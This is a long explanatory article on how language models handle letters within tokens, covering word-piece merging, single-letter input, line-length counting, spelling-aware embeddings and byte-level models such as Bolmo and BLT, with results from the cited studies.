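| err · or | 0.48 |
| fo · lder | 0.94 |
| fo · od | 0.51 |

"Error" and "poor" share their second piece, "or", so any difference between them at that position must come from the first piece. When the researchers replaced the attention output at "or" in "error" with the one from "poor", the hidden state moved towards "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, a replacement in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) raised the average similarity to the other word from about 0.43 to 0.71, closing 53% of the gap to the 0.95 that the other word reaches on its own.

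In pairs of words that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", replacing the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, but replacing the MLP output in the same layer closed 53%. Attention thus carries information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the current one. Busigin and Pinter found that attention and the MLP had the same roles in twelve models, although some models needed up to ten layers. When they split words into six pieces, Llama 2 needed about six layers instead of two.

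When a model fails to combine the pieces of a word, its predictions change. When the similarity was in the top fifth, the model's most likely next token was the same as for the intact word in 78% of cases, compared with 24% in the bottom fifth. The model combined "ad" and "vanced" into "advanced", but failed to combine "advance" and "d". It instead predicted continuations such as "raft", apparently treating the "d" as the start of a new word.

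Kaplan and colleagues think the MLPs retrieve a stored representation of the word, while Busigin and Pinter think the MLPs compute one from its pieces. When Busigin and Pinter gradually increased the strength of the layer 1 MLP's output from zero to normal, the similarity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They argue that retrieval would have produced a sudden jump.

Retrieval could produce a smooth rise too. If the MLP looked up a stored list of numbers v and added it to the hidden state h, changing the strength α of its output would give

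h + αv

which also changes smoothly with α. A better test would vary the MLP's *input*, for example by gradually weakening the signal from the first piece, and check whether the output shifts gradually or jumps from one word to another.

### Words given as single letters

The most extreme split gives the model one letter per token. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* tested three instruction-trained models on multiple-choice questions in this form. At every letter and layer, the researchers compared the hidden state with the embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary and recorded the five best matches. The recovery score is the share of the question's usual tokens that appear anywhere among these matches:

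recovery = (usual tokens found) / (all different usual tokens in the question)

If a question normally has 20 different tokens and 15 of them appear among the matches at some layer, the score for that layer is 75%. The table shows each model's highest score at any layer on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

| Model | Accuracy, usual tokens | Accuracy, single letters | Highest recovery score |
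|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 96.8% | 93.3% | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 95.6% | 93.3% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 88.6% | 52.8% | 69.9% |

All three models represent many of the usual tokens internally, although they receive only letters. A stricter score, which counts a token only if it appears at its own letters, was slightly lower but showed the same pattern. Qwen recovers fewer tokens than Llama but loses far less accuracy, so a model's highest recovery score doesn't predict how well it works with letters alone. The study instead emphasises recovery in early layers, which is stronger in the larger models of a family. Accuracy on the same questions fell by 24.5 percentage points in the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested, which has 1.5 billion parameters, but by only 2.3 points in the 7-billion-parameter model.

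To find out whether the models use the recovered tokens, the researchers removed them from the hidden states. If w is the row of the output matrix for the token "gas", they changed the hidden state h at each of the letters g, a and s to

h − (h · w) w

If w has length 1, this removes exactly the part of h that points towards "gas" and leaves the rest unchanged. The researchers did this from a chosen layer to the end of the model. Accuracy dropped substantially when they started in the early layers, where tokens first become readable, and hardly at all when they started late. In Llama, only about a quarter of the tokens are readable early on, but removing them still greatly reduced accuracy. The study gives the size of these drops only in charts.

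This is good evidence that the models use something in those directions early on, but the study doesn't report whether removing unrelated directions also lowers accuracy. It also measures recovery with the embedding table but removes directions taken from the output matrix. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, these are separate sets of numbers, so the removed direction may not be the one that made the token readable.

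The researchers avoided both problems with another intervention, which blocked information from passing between the letters of each word in the first five layers. Recovery scores fell in all three models. In one example, they did this only to the letters of "France" in a question about its capital. The probability of "Paris" fell from 99.98% to 18%, while Rome rose to 17% and Berlin to 12%. The model still processed the question as a request for a capital city, but it no longer reliably identified the country.

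### Why unusual splits cause so little trouble

*Broken Tokens?* used 20 benchmarks to measure how well models cope with text that is split in unusual ways. It compared normal tokenisation with random splits into smaller pieces and with splits into single letters. The table shows what share of their normal scores three instruction-trained models kept on average.

| Model | Random splits | Single letters |
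|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These averages somewhat overstate how much the models understood, because many of the questions are multiple choice. OLMo kept 43% of its ARC-Easy score with single letters, falling from 85.4% to 36.4%, but most of these questions have four options, so guessing alone would keep about 29%.

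Still, Qwen's results are remarkable because its tokeniser always splits the same text in the same way, so the model had little or no practice with most of these splits. A shared representation of the word would explain how it handles them. If " strawberry" and "str", "aw", "berry" lead to similar hidden states, the later layers can apply what they learned about the word in one form to the other. Without such a representation, the model would have to learn separately for each split that strawberries are red and edible and grow on low plants. The general argument for reusable representations thus applies to meaning as well as to letters.

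Kaplan and colleagues' test with capitals supports this explanation most directly. Llama 2 answered nearly as well for names split into pieces as for whole ones, but did much worse when the researchers switched off the outputs that matched the country. *Broken Tokens?* covers many more tasks but measures only the answers, so it can't show how the models reach them.

The evidence is weaker for misspellings. At the best layer, the hidden state after a typing error matched the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases, so the two forms can converge. It is reasonable to infer that the model then uses facts about the correct word, but this test did not measure that.

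New compounds such as "strawberryproof" are the hardest case. If MLPs only retrieve stored words, they have nothing to retrieve for the compound, although later layers could still use "strawberry" and "proof" separately. If MLPs compute a representation from the pieces, they might also produce one for a word new to the model. Busigin and Pinter tested only words with their own token, so their results cannot show which of these happens.

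Kaplan and colleagues also put the combined representations to practical use by turning the hidden states of about 10,100 words from Wikipedia text into new single tokens for Llama 2. They trained a small adjustment to the new vocabulary entries and left the rest of the model unchanged. The text then took 10.5% fewer tokens, and the model predicted the next token correctly 51.9% of the time, compared with 52.2% before. In Arabic, however, they could add only 16% of the words they tried, because the model could not repeat the others from a single hidden state.

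### Meaning without spelling

A representation that stays the same when a word is split differently or mistyped is useful for meaning but can be a problem for spelling. If "strawberry" and "strawberrry" produce the same hidden state, that state cannot show whether the input had the extra r.

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* that information about individual tokens becomes harder to read as a model combines them. They trained linear probes on Llama 2 and Llama 3 to identify the current token, the three before it and the next one from a single hidden state. After the early layers, the probes could still identify the current and previous tokens at most positions, but their accuracy dropped sharply at the last token of a long word or a name such as "Star Wars". The drop was much smaller at the first and middle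 tokens, so the effect is specific to the position where the model combines the tokens into a whole word or name.

Feucht and colleagues turned this drop into a score for finding the sequences that a model treats as units. For a sequence of n tokens, it is

ψ = (drops for tokens inside the sequence − drops for tokens outside it) / (2n + 1)

where each drop is the fall in a probe's probability for the correct token between layers 1 and 9. From 500 Wikipedia articles, the method extracted about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2. Of these, 44.9% were words or names of several tokens, but the method found less than 2% of all such words in the articles. For Llama 3, only 5% of about 900 sequences were words or names.

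The score rises not only when information about a sequence's own tokens is lost, but also when the surrounding tokens become easier to read. For a sequence of three tokens, four of the seven terms concern tokens inside it, so losing all information about them would contribute at most 4/7, or 0.57. "Lower case", the highest-scoring sequence in another set of texts, has three tokens and scored 0.74, so at least 0.17 of its score must come from the surrounding tokens.

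The model can still recover tokens that the probes fail to detect. In Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test, the same Llama 2 model wrote out all the tokens of a word from a single hidden state, even when that state came from a layer where the probes already did badly. Most likely, the hidden state identifies the word, and the model then retrieves the tokens to write. Similarly, once the pieces have merged, the model has to retrieve the word's spelling, as it does for a word that arrives as a single token.

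For a misspelled word, this would give the standard spelling instead of the one in the text. The original tokens remain at earlier positions, so the model could still use them, but it doesn't always do so successfully. *Broken Tokens?* found that Llama 3.1 models could recognise words split into unusual tokens but couldn't reliably tell whether they were spelled correctly. When asked to repeat these words and correct any typing errors, the base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-trained model 92.0%. But when asked to pick the misspelled word from a pair in which the other was only split unusually, they scored 48.2% and 55.8%, close to chance.

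The base models also wrote worse when the prompt was given as single letters. They produced text such as "I aam glade", apparently because they continued the prompt as if it were misspelled text. Instruction training largely prevented this, because it teaches a model to answer fluently whatever the style of the question.

The same study found that letter-by-letter input raised the instruction-trained model's accuracy at counting a letter from 66.5% to 73.5%. But it lowered the model's score on CUTE, which combines letter tasks with matching tasks on whole words, from 68.0% to 52.7%. Letter-by-letter input can therefore help a model count letters but make other tasks harder because the input is unfamiliar.

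Models also seem to use partly separate routes for copying meaning and exact form. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified some attention heads that copy the next token and others that copy the meaning of a whole word. Switching off the first group in Llama 2 prevented it from copying random tokens but did not harm translation. Switching off the second group made the model worse at translating and finding synonyms, but not at exact copying.

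When researchers switched off 32 of Llama 2's token-copying heads, the model paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have copied exactly. They compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which a patient read "canary" as "parrot". They also transferred the output of the meaning-copying heads from a Spanish–Italian translation prompt to a Japanese–Chinese one, and the model then often gave the Chinese word for the Spanish input. These heads could not have been carrying a particular spelling, because Spanish and Chinese use different scripts.

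These studies show that a model can recognise a word and use its meaning without having its exact form readily available. None of them tested whether information about individual letters disappears. The letter-count probes described in the previous section still work at the last token of a word, so the merged representation must retain some of this information.

### Counting the characters in a line

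Language models can still learn to count characters accurately when this helps them predict their training text. Many documents, such as old emails, court rulings and computer code, break their lines at a fixed width. To predict where a line ends, a model has to compare the number of characters already in the line with the width of earlier lines, then check whether the next word fits in the remaining space.

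In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the line breaks with high probability at every width. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42. The next word, "aluminum", would add ten more with its space and full stop, so the model starts a new line.

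The hidden states encode the count as a position along a curve. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation between the average hidden states for counts from 1 to 150. The curve bends back and forth through a small space, which keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable. A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts clearly apart, and giving each count its own dimension would use too many.

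A curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the line width. In a simplified version with only two dimensions, the count i is a point on a circle at the angle θi, and the width k is a point at the angle θk. If an attention head turns the count by a further θε, the match between the two points is

cos(θ(i + ε − k))

This is greatest when k = i + ε, meaning that ε characters remain. The method resembles the circular one that small networks use for modular addition. If the model stored each quantity as a single number, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing instead of peaking near the end of the line. Claude combines several such heads with different offsets to estimate the remaining space precisely.

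The model then compares this estimate with the length of the word it is about to write. It represents the two quantities almost at right angles to each other, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not.

As the previous section mentioned, removing the count from the hidden states mainly affects the prediction of line breaks. In the "aluminum" example, the researchers went further and replaced the average hidden state for 42 characters, μ₄₂, with the one for another count c:

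new hidden state = old hidden state − μ₄₂ + μ_c

Changing only the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line. This kind of experiment is still missing for letter counts.

The researchers could also disrupt the count by inserting "@@" into an ordinary sentence. Some files that record changes to computer code use these symbols to mark where a line's content begins. With "@@" present, the heads that normally attend to the last line break partly attended to the symbols instead, and the model no longer predicted the next break correctly. Of the 180 character pairs they tried, most had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly symbols used in code.

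A model can keep track of how many characters are in a line and still miscount the r's in "strawberry", because the line count depends only on how long each token is, not on which letters it contains. Attention heads in the first layer estimate the count by allowing about four characters for each token since the last line break, then correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. The second layer refines the estimate.

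The task requires only the total of each token's row in the count table described earlier. That total doesn't identify the letters, since "table" has the same total as "berry" but no r. Training provides far more evidence about totals than about counts of particular letters, because every line break in a wrapped document depends on the lengths of the tokens before it, while few texts depend on how many r's their words contain. Even a model with 70 million parameters learns to predict line breaks.

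The two tasks also differ in how precise the count has to be. Probes of Claude's early layers were typically off by about five characters. An error of that size is tolerable in the middle of a long line but too large for a question whose answer is usually 1, 2 or 3.

The line-break result makes it less likely that models miscount letters mainly because they have trouble adding across tokens. Claude adds up the lengths of many tokens within its first few layers, without writing anything out. If a model stored the number of r's in each token as reliably as the token's length, similar attention heads could in principle add those numbers too.

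## What changes when models are given the letters

A model that miscounts letters may never have learned how its tokens are spelled, or it may have learned the spellings but be unable to use them in a single pass through its layers. Developers have tried several remedies. Each removes only some of these obstacles, so the results help show how much of the error comes from tokenisation.

| Remedy | What it gives the model | What the model still has to do |
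|---|---|---|
| Spelling out | a separate token and a separate step for each letter | know the spelling |
| Running code | an exact count | copy the word correctly |
| Varied splits in training | more indirect evidence about spelling | learn the letters and how to use them |
| Spelling bee embeddings | the letters of each token, at the input | learn how to use them |
| Intervention training | a fixed place for each letter in the hidden state | solve the rest of the task |
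| Byte-level input | the bytes of the text | learn how to use them |

### Spelling out and running code

To count the r's in "strawberry", a model can write one letter at a time and update a running count.

| Letter | s | t | r | a | w | b | e | r | r | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r's so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Each step requires only the previous count and the letter just written, which is now a token of its own. The model no longer has to retrieve ten letters and add them up in one pass. But it still has to produce the correct spelling itself, because the question doesn't supply the letters.

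This worked well for the ordinary words in Xu and Ma's tests but less well for Zhang and colleagues' long random strings. The chance of a mistake grows with the number of letters. If a model has a 1% chance of a mistake at each letter, it will make at least one in about 10% of ten-letter words and 30% of 35-letter strings.

A model that succeeds this way must have known the letters. The results therefore fit only a narrower version of the tokenisation explanation, in which tokenisation leaves the letters in a form that the model cannot easily use in a direct answer.

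In its published system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), Anthropic told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to number each letter before giving a count. The prompts for the Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, no longer included this instruction. Training can produce the same habit. The newer Claude models that Halimeh and colleagues tested usually wrote out the letters even with reasoning switched off.

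A model that can run code also doesn't need to know the spelling. In Python, `"strawberry".count("r")` returns 3. The model can write this line by copying the word's tokens from the question, so a correct answer doesn't show whether it knows the letters.

The remaining errors come from copying the word and from the program. If the question contains "strawberrry" and the model corrects the spelling as it copies, the program will give an exact count for the wrong word. Python's `count` is also case-sensitive, so `"Strawberry".count("s")` returns 0.

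### Varied splits in training

Other remedies keep the tokens but give the model more information about what they contain. *StochasTok* (2025) tokenises the training text normally, then picks tokens at random and replaces each with two shorter tokens from the vocabulary that spell the same string. "Berry" might become "ber" and "ry" in one place and "b" and "erry" in another. The pieces can be split again, so some words end up split into single letters.

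The text stays the same while its division into tokens varies, so the model learns that several sequences of tokens stand for one word. Misspellings and capital letters in ordinary text already provide this kind of evidence, but in smaller amounts. Kaushal and Mahowald tested the same idea on a small scale with random splits.

Models trained with StochasTok learned letter games, including counting letters and finding strings inside words, better than models trained with one fixed split of the text. The method also helped models that had already finished their main training. These gains support the tokenisation explanation, because the method adds no questions about letters and only changes how the tokeniser divides the text. The models still needed practice on the games before they could use what they had learned.

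### Adding the spelling to the embeddings

Rabe and colleagues give the model the spelling directly. Their spelling bee embeddings add a table with one row of numbers for each of the 256 possible bytes. For a token t, the method looks up the rows for its first 16 bytes, rotates each row according to the byte's position in the token, and adds them up:

e_chars(t) = (1/α) × [R₁(e_b₁) + R₂(e_b₂) + … + R₁₆(e_b₁₆)]

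Here e_bᵢ is the row for the byte in position i, Rᵢ is the rotation for that position, and α is a constant that keeps the sum about as large as an ordinary embedding. The model then receives the average of this sum and the token's usual embedding:

e_bee(t) = ½ × [e_tok(t) + e_chars(t)]

Without the rotations, the sum for "berry" would be

e_b + e_e + 2e_r + e_y + 11e_null

divided by α, where the 11 null bytes fill the unused positions. This is the token's row in the count table described earlier, written as a single list of numbers. It contains the count of every letter, and the null bytes even indicate the token's length. The rotations add the order, which separates "stale" from "steal".

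The researchers trained pairs of models, one with the added spelling and one without, on the same text in the same order. They labelled the models as having 44 to 816 million parameters. At every size, the added spelling improved predictions by about as much as 8% more computation would. For the 106-million-parameter model, the advantage persisted with ten times as much training text.

They also tested the largest pair on letters, with three worked examples in each prompt.

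| Task | Ordinary embeddings | Spelling bee embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a given position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Write a word backwards | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These scores are low for a model that receives the answer to the counting question in its input. The test uses words of 4 to 10 letters, in which any particular letter seldom occurs more than once, so the correct count is usually 0 or 1. Unless the test balances its answers, a program that always prints the more common of the two would probably score over 40%. The rise to 27.4% could therefore come partly from the model learning which answers are likely. The improvement in naming letters is smaller but easier to interpret, because the ordinary model did about as well as a program that always answers "e", and the model given the letters did better.

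When asked to reverse a word, both models wrote it forwards, for example "wheat" instead of "taehw". The model with the added spelling had the letters and their order but had not learned how to reverse them. Ordinary web text contains few reversed words, so this failure is not surprising.

One of the researchers' controls complicates the claim that spelling improves general predictions. They shuffled the spelling table so that each token received the letters of a randomly chosen token. The accompanying table shows the loss, a measure of prediction error, for this and other versions of the largest model.

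| Version | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | 2.912 |
| Full spelling bee embeddings | 2.897 |
| No information about letter order | 2.899 |
| Letters of a random token | 2.901 |
| First letter only | 2.907 |
| Spelling only, without the usual embedding | 2.915 |

The correct spelling lowered the loss by 0.015 and the wrong (shuffled) spelling by 0.011, so most of the gain in prediction does not depend on the letters being right. The reason is unclear. Extra parameters shared by all tokens are not enough to explain it, because adding one shared row to every embedding did not help at this size. Rabe and colleagues measured only the loss for the shuffled version. Testing it on the letter tasks would show how much of the gain in counting comes from correct spelling.

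The version in the last row of the table has no separate embedding for each token, which removes 154 million parameters, yet it predicts text almost as well as the ordinary model. The layers can evidently derive most of the information they need about a word from a code for its letters, much as Llama 2 can build a representation of a word from its pieces.

It might be possible to add these embeddings to an existing model, but the researchers trained all of theirs from scratch. Cosma and colleagues' character module, which also supplies letters alongside tokens, helped models learn much faster when they were trained on tasks that required letter skills. The spelling bee models had no such training, which is probably why the same kind of information helped them much less.

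### Training letters into the hidden state

In *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) used causal interventions to train a model rather than to study one. They chose where the model should store each letter, then penalised it when the letters in those places did not control its answers.

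They used T5-small, whose hidden states have 512 numbers. In the first layer, they reserved 16 numbers for each letter of a token. With room for 16 letters, this takes up half of the hidden state and leaves the rest for other information. For the task of reversing a string, one training step works as follows:

1. Choose two inputs, such as "abc" and "def".
2. Pick a letter from each, such as the c of "abc" and the d of "def".
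3. Work out what should happen if d replaces c. The string becomes "abd", so the reversed answer is "dba".
4. Run the model on "abc", but replace the 16 numbers for c with those for d from the other input.
5. Adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to answer "dba".

Training combines this with ordinary examples:

total error = λ₁ × (error on ordinary examples) + λ₂ × (error on exchanged letters)

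where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each part. Because the exchange can move a letter from the first position to the third, the model has to represent d in the same way wherever it occurs. A probe might find a separate pattern for each position, or a pattern that the model never uses. Here the training itself makes the patterns general and connects them to the answer.

The method can also handle tokens missing from the task's training data. To reverse the unseen token "stressed", the researchers fill its place with familiar tokens of the same total length. They then overwrite the numbers representing each letter with the average representation of s, t, r and so on. The model can then apply the procedure it has learned and write "desserts".

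Giving the model the letters separates knowing a word's spelling from manipulating its letters, two abilities that most tests combine. The spelling of "stressed" comes from a list outside the model, so the model can reverse the word without already knowing how to spell it. A correct answer shows that the model learned a procedure for reversing letters that works for new tokens once it has their spelling. Huang and colleagues report that their method made models considerably more robust on unseen sequences of tokens than standard training did.

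Intervention-trained models were compared with models that read single characters on six tasks. The character-level models remained better at reversing strings and at other tasks that depended little on meaning and context together. The intervention-trained models did better on tasks that required both, such as correcting "actuall" to "actual" in "the actuall name" but to "actually" in "was actuall happy".

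The other was a word search in a string such as "augustmacaronihsilgneerg". The hidden words can overlap, and they run backwards because a tokeniser could otherwise reveal them by keeping them whole. A model asked for a colour should find "green", and one asked for a language should find "english". The researchers also tested definitions reworded from another dictionary.

These results suggest that the best input depends on the task. Single characters make it easier to rearrange letters, while tokens probably make it easier to use the meaning of words. A model that receives tokens but also represents their letters can have both advantages.

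### Converting a finished model to bytes

Byte-level models go further by reading text without a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Developers have usually had to train them from scratch. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) points out that this is expensive and makes it hard to keep up with improvements in token-based models. Researchers at Ai2 and several universities developed a way to convert existing models instead, which they call byteification. They applied it to Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and named the result Bolmo.

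The conversion keeps the main layers of Olmo 3, which contain most of what it has learned. It adds new parts before and after them:

1. One new layer, the local encoder, reads the bytes and computes a list of numbers for each.
2. A boundary predictor decides where each chunk of text ends.
3. The model produces one list of numbers per chunk and passes it to the main layers of Olmo 3.
4. Four further new layers, the local decoder, use the output to write the next bytes.

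The boundary predictor compares the current byte with the one after it. If k is a list of numbers computed from the current byte and q one computed from the next, the score for ending the chunk is

boundary score = ½ × [1 − cos(q, k)]

This value is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they point in opposite directions. Looking one byte ahead matters because a chunk such as "flower" may be complete or may continue as "flowers". Bolmo cannot look ahead when it generates text because the next byte does not exist yet, so its local decoder chooses from 512 symbols instead of 256. Each byte has two versions, one of which also marks the end of the chunk.

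Training has two stages. In the first, the main layers stay frozen while the new parts learn to imitate the original embeddings and output. The boundary predictor learns to cut text where Olmo 3's tokeniser would. The local encoder learns to produce chunks that lead to the same hidden states as the original tokens after four of the main layers. The local decoder learns to give each chunk the same probability as the original model gave the token. For "berry", this means that

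P(b) × P(e | b) × P(r | be) × P(r | ber) × P(y and end | berr)

should equal the probability that Olmo 3 gave to the single token "berry" after the same text. This stage uses text amounting to 9.8 billion of the original model's tokens.

In the second stage, the researchers train the whole model to predict the next byte, using another 39.3 billion tokens' worth of text. This lets the main layers adapt to information about bytes that the original embeddings lacked. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), LMU Munich's announcement of the study's publication in *Nature* that October, the conversion takes less than 1% of the training such a model typically needs. That figure excludes the training of Olmo 3, which Bolmo inherits.

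At the same average chunk size, Bolmo generates about 125 bytes per second, compared with 150 for the original. It becomes faster if it learns to use chunks of more than about 6.6 bytes. A token-based model can also use longer chunks, but only with a larger vocabulary, which eventually makes it slower to compute a probability for every token.

The main layers also remain compatible with later versions of Olmo 3. The researchers calculated how the parameters of a version trained to follow instructions differed from those of the basic model, and added the differences to Bolmo. Without further training, Bolmo's score on a test of following instructions rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, compared with 66.9% for the token-based version. The main layers can evidently work with a representation of a word whether it comes from an embedding table or from bytes.

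### Letters or letter exercises

*AI聊天機器人學會「逐位元」閱讀 精細理解文字能力大躍進* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the *Nature* study, gives scores of 78.1 for Bolmo and 54.3 for Olmo 3 on character tasks. The developers' detailed results, released before the journal publication, differ slightly. On CUTE, the test by Edman and colleagues, Bolmo scored 78.6 and Olmo 3 scored 56.9. On EXECUTE, a related test that covers other languages, they scored 71.6 and 55.1.

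The bytes may not account for the whole difference, because the developers also added exercises in spelling words out, reversing them, and swapping, deleting and replacing letters. The exercises used 150,000 English words, none of which appeared in CUTE's test questions. They made up only 0.04% of the available training text, or 75 million tokens. The model was trained on less than a third of that text, so it probably received about 20 million tokens of exercises.

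To separate the effect of the training data from the effect of using bytes, the developers trained the original Olmo 3 further on the same mixture of text, including the exercises, but kept its token input.

| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3 with extra training | Bolmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUTE | 56.9 | 72.9 | 78.6 |
| EXECUTE | 55.1 | 69.2 | 71.6 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 49.8 | 48.9 |
| Programming | 39.5 | 37.8 | 40.7 |
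| Multiple choice, science | 66.3 | 66.1 | 65.5 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 77.7 | 76.6 | 75.8 |
| Other questions and text completion | 72.4 | 71.7 | 70.9 |

The extra training alone raised the CUTE score by 16.0 points, and the conversion to bytes added another 5.7. On EXECUTE, the gains were 14.1 and 2.4. About three quarters of Bolmo's advantage on CUTE and 85% on EXECUTE therefore came without any change to the tokens. Access to letters may not explain all of the rest, because Bolmo also has slightly more parameters and its new parts received additional training in the first stage.

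The token-based model's improvement is evidence about general representations. CUTE mostly tests words that are single tokens, and the exercises did not include those words. The model could not have learned the answers from the exercises, and in most cases it probably did not learn the spellings from them either. It must have become better at using spellings it already knew. The exercises were only in English, yet scores rose for other languages too, as we would expect if the model had learned general procedures. Some of the gain may also come from familiarity with the question format.

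The same comparison explains many of the losses. Bolmo scored 6.4 points lower than Olmo 3 in mathematics, but the token-based version with extra training also scored 5.5 points lower. The narrower mixture of text probably caused both models to forget some of what Olmo 3 had learned. In one programming test, HumanEval, Olmo 3 solved 49.0% of problems on the first attempt and Bolmo 40.6%. Bolmo did better when given 16 attempts, solving 74.7% compared with 71.1%, which is why its overall programming score is higher. The researchers also converted Qwen3 and Llama 3, but they have tested the method only up to about 8 billion parameters.

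A smaller conversion shows how little bytes help by themselves. OLMo 2, an earlier model with about a billion parameters, scored 27.5 on CUTE before conversion and 28.8 after the first stage, when it already read bytes. The small gain is understandable because the main layers were frozen and the new encoder had learned to reproduce the old embeddings almost perfectly, with a similarity of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match. The main layers therefore received nearly the same information about letters as before. After full training with the second stage, the score reached 60.0, but there is no token-based model of this size with the same extra training to compare it with.

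The developers found that byte-level models did not learn these skills in such a short training run without the letter exercises. They suggest that longer training or more varied text might have the same effect as the exercises.

### Models that learn their own chunks

Bolmo's boundaries imitate those of a tokeniser, but other byte-level models choose theirs differently. BLT, a family of models from Meta with up to 8 billion parameters, starts a new chunk where the next byte is hard to predict. Its measure is the entropy

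H = −Σ p(b) log p(b)

summed over all possible next bytes b, where p(b) is the probability that a small helper model gives to each. After "strawberr", the y is almost certain and the entropy is close to zero, so BLT can keep it in the same chunk. At the start of a new word, many letters are possible and the entropy is high. This way, the model spends more computation on the parts of the text that are difficult.

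*From Bytes to Ideas* (Videau, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that groups bytes into words, then words into pairs, and then into groups of up to four. H-Nets, or hierarchical networks, also work at several levels, but they learn the boundaries between groups together with the rest of the model. Cartesia's *From Tokens to Bytes I*, a post from October 2026, shows a two-level H-Net dividing "The end of tokens" into four chunks, one for each word, and then combining the first three into "The end of".

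Cartesia, which develops H-Nets, reports that one-level models needed as little as a third to a fifth of the computation of comparable token-based models. It also reports that a larger two-level model matched an open token-based model with 3 billion parameters, using a tenth of the computation and training data. If other developers get similar savings, the main practical reason for using tokens will no longer apply.

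These results measure efficiency in general language tasks, not letter skills. Two earlier H-Nets, with 1.3 and 1.6 billion parameters, did poorly on letter skills, scoring 17.4 and 24.2 on CUTE, below the token-based OLMo 2's 27.5. This comparison does not fairly test bytes against tokens, because the models were trained on different text and OLMo 2 was probably trained on much more of it.

### Errors that remain

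Larger byte-level models trained from scratch do not reliably beat token-based models either. EvaByte, TFree-Hat and BLT, with roughly 6 to 11 billion parameters, scored 50.8, 54.2 and 52.3 on CUTE, compared with 56.9 for Olmo 3, which receives tokens. If the only obstacle were that tokens hide the letters, all three should have scored higher than Olmo 3.

Bolmo's developers think that Olmo 3 made up for its disadvantage with more training. Meta's comparison of BLT with a token-based Llama 3 model trained on the same text supports this. BLT scored more than 25 points higher on CUTE, although some of the gap may come from how the models format their answers. Access to bytes therefore seems to help a model learn letter skills earlier, as in Cosma and colleagues' experiments, while a token-based model can catch up with enough training.

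Even with access to letters, BLT was hardly better than the token-based Llama at inserting or deleting a letter, though it spelled almost every word correctly. Copying letters in order is simple for a model that reads them one by one, but editing them requires a procedure that ordinary text seldom demonstrates. *Byte Language Models* reports near-perfect editing scores, which show that byte-level models can learn such procedures.

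The design of these models may make some tasks harder. In Bolmo, only the new outer layers process individual bytes. The main layers still receive one list of numbers per chunk, so they can count letters only if the local encoder includes the letters in that list. A model that groups "strawberry" into one chunk faces much the same problem as one that receives it as a single token, except that it can compute the letters from the input instead of relying on spellings memorised in training.

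Some characters take more than one byte. "München" has seven letters but eight bytes, because ü takes two, and most Chinese characters take three. A byte-level model that counts bytes correctly will miscount the letters in such words unless it has learned which bytes belong together.

To measure the effects of access to letters and practice with them separately, researchers would need four versions of the same model, reading either tokens or bytes and trained either with or without letter exercises. All four should have the same number of training steps and, apart from the exercises, the same text. Bolmo's developers published full results for the token and byte models trained with exercises, but not for equally trained versions without them. Full results for those two versions would show whether exercises help more when a model can read the letters or mainly teach it to use spellings it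 has already learned.
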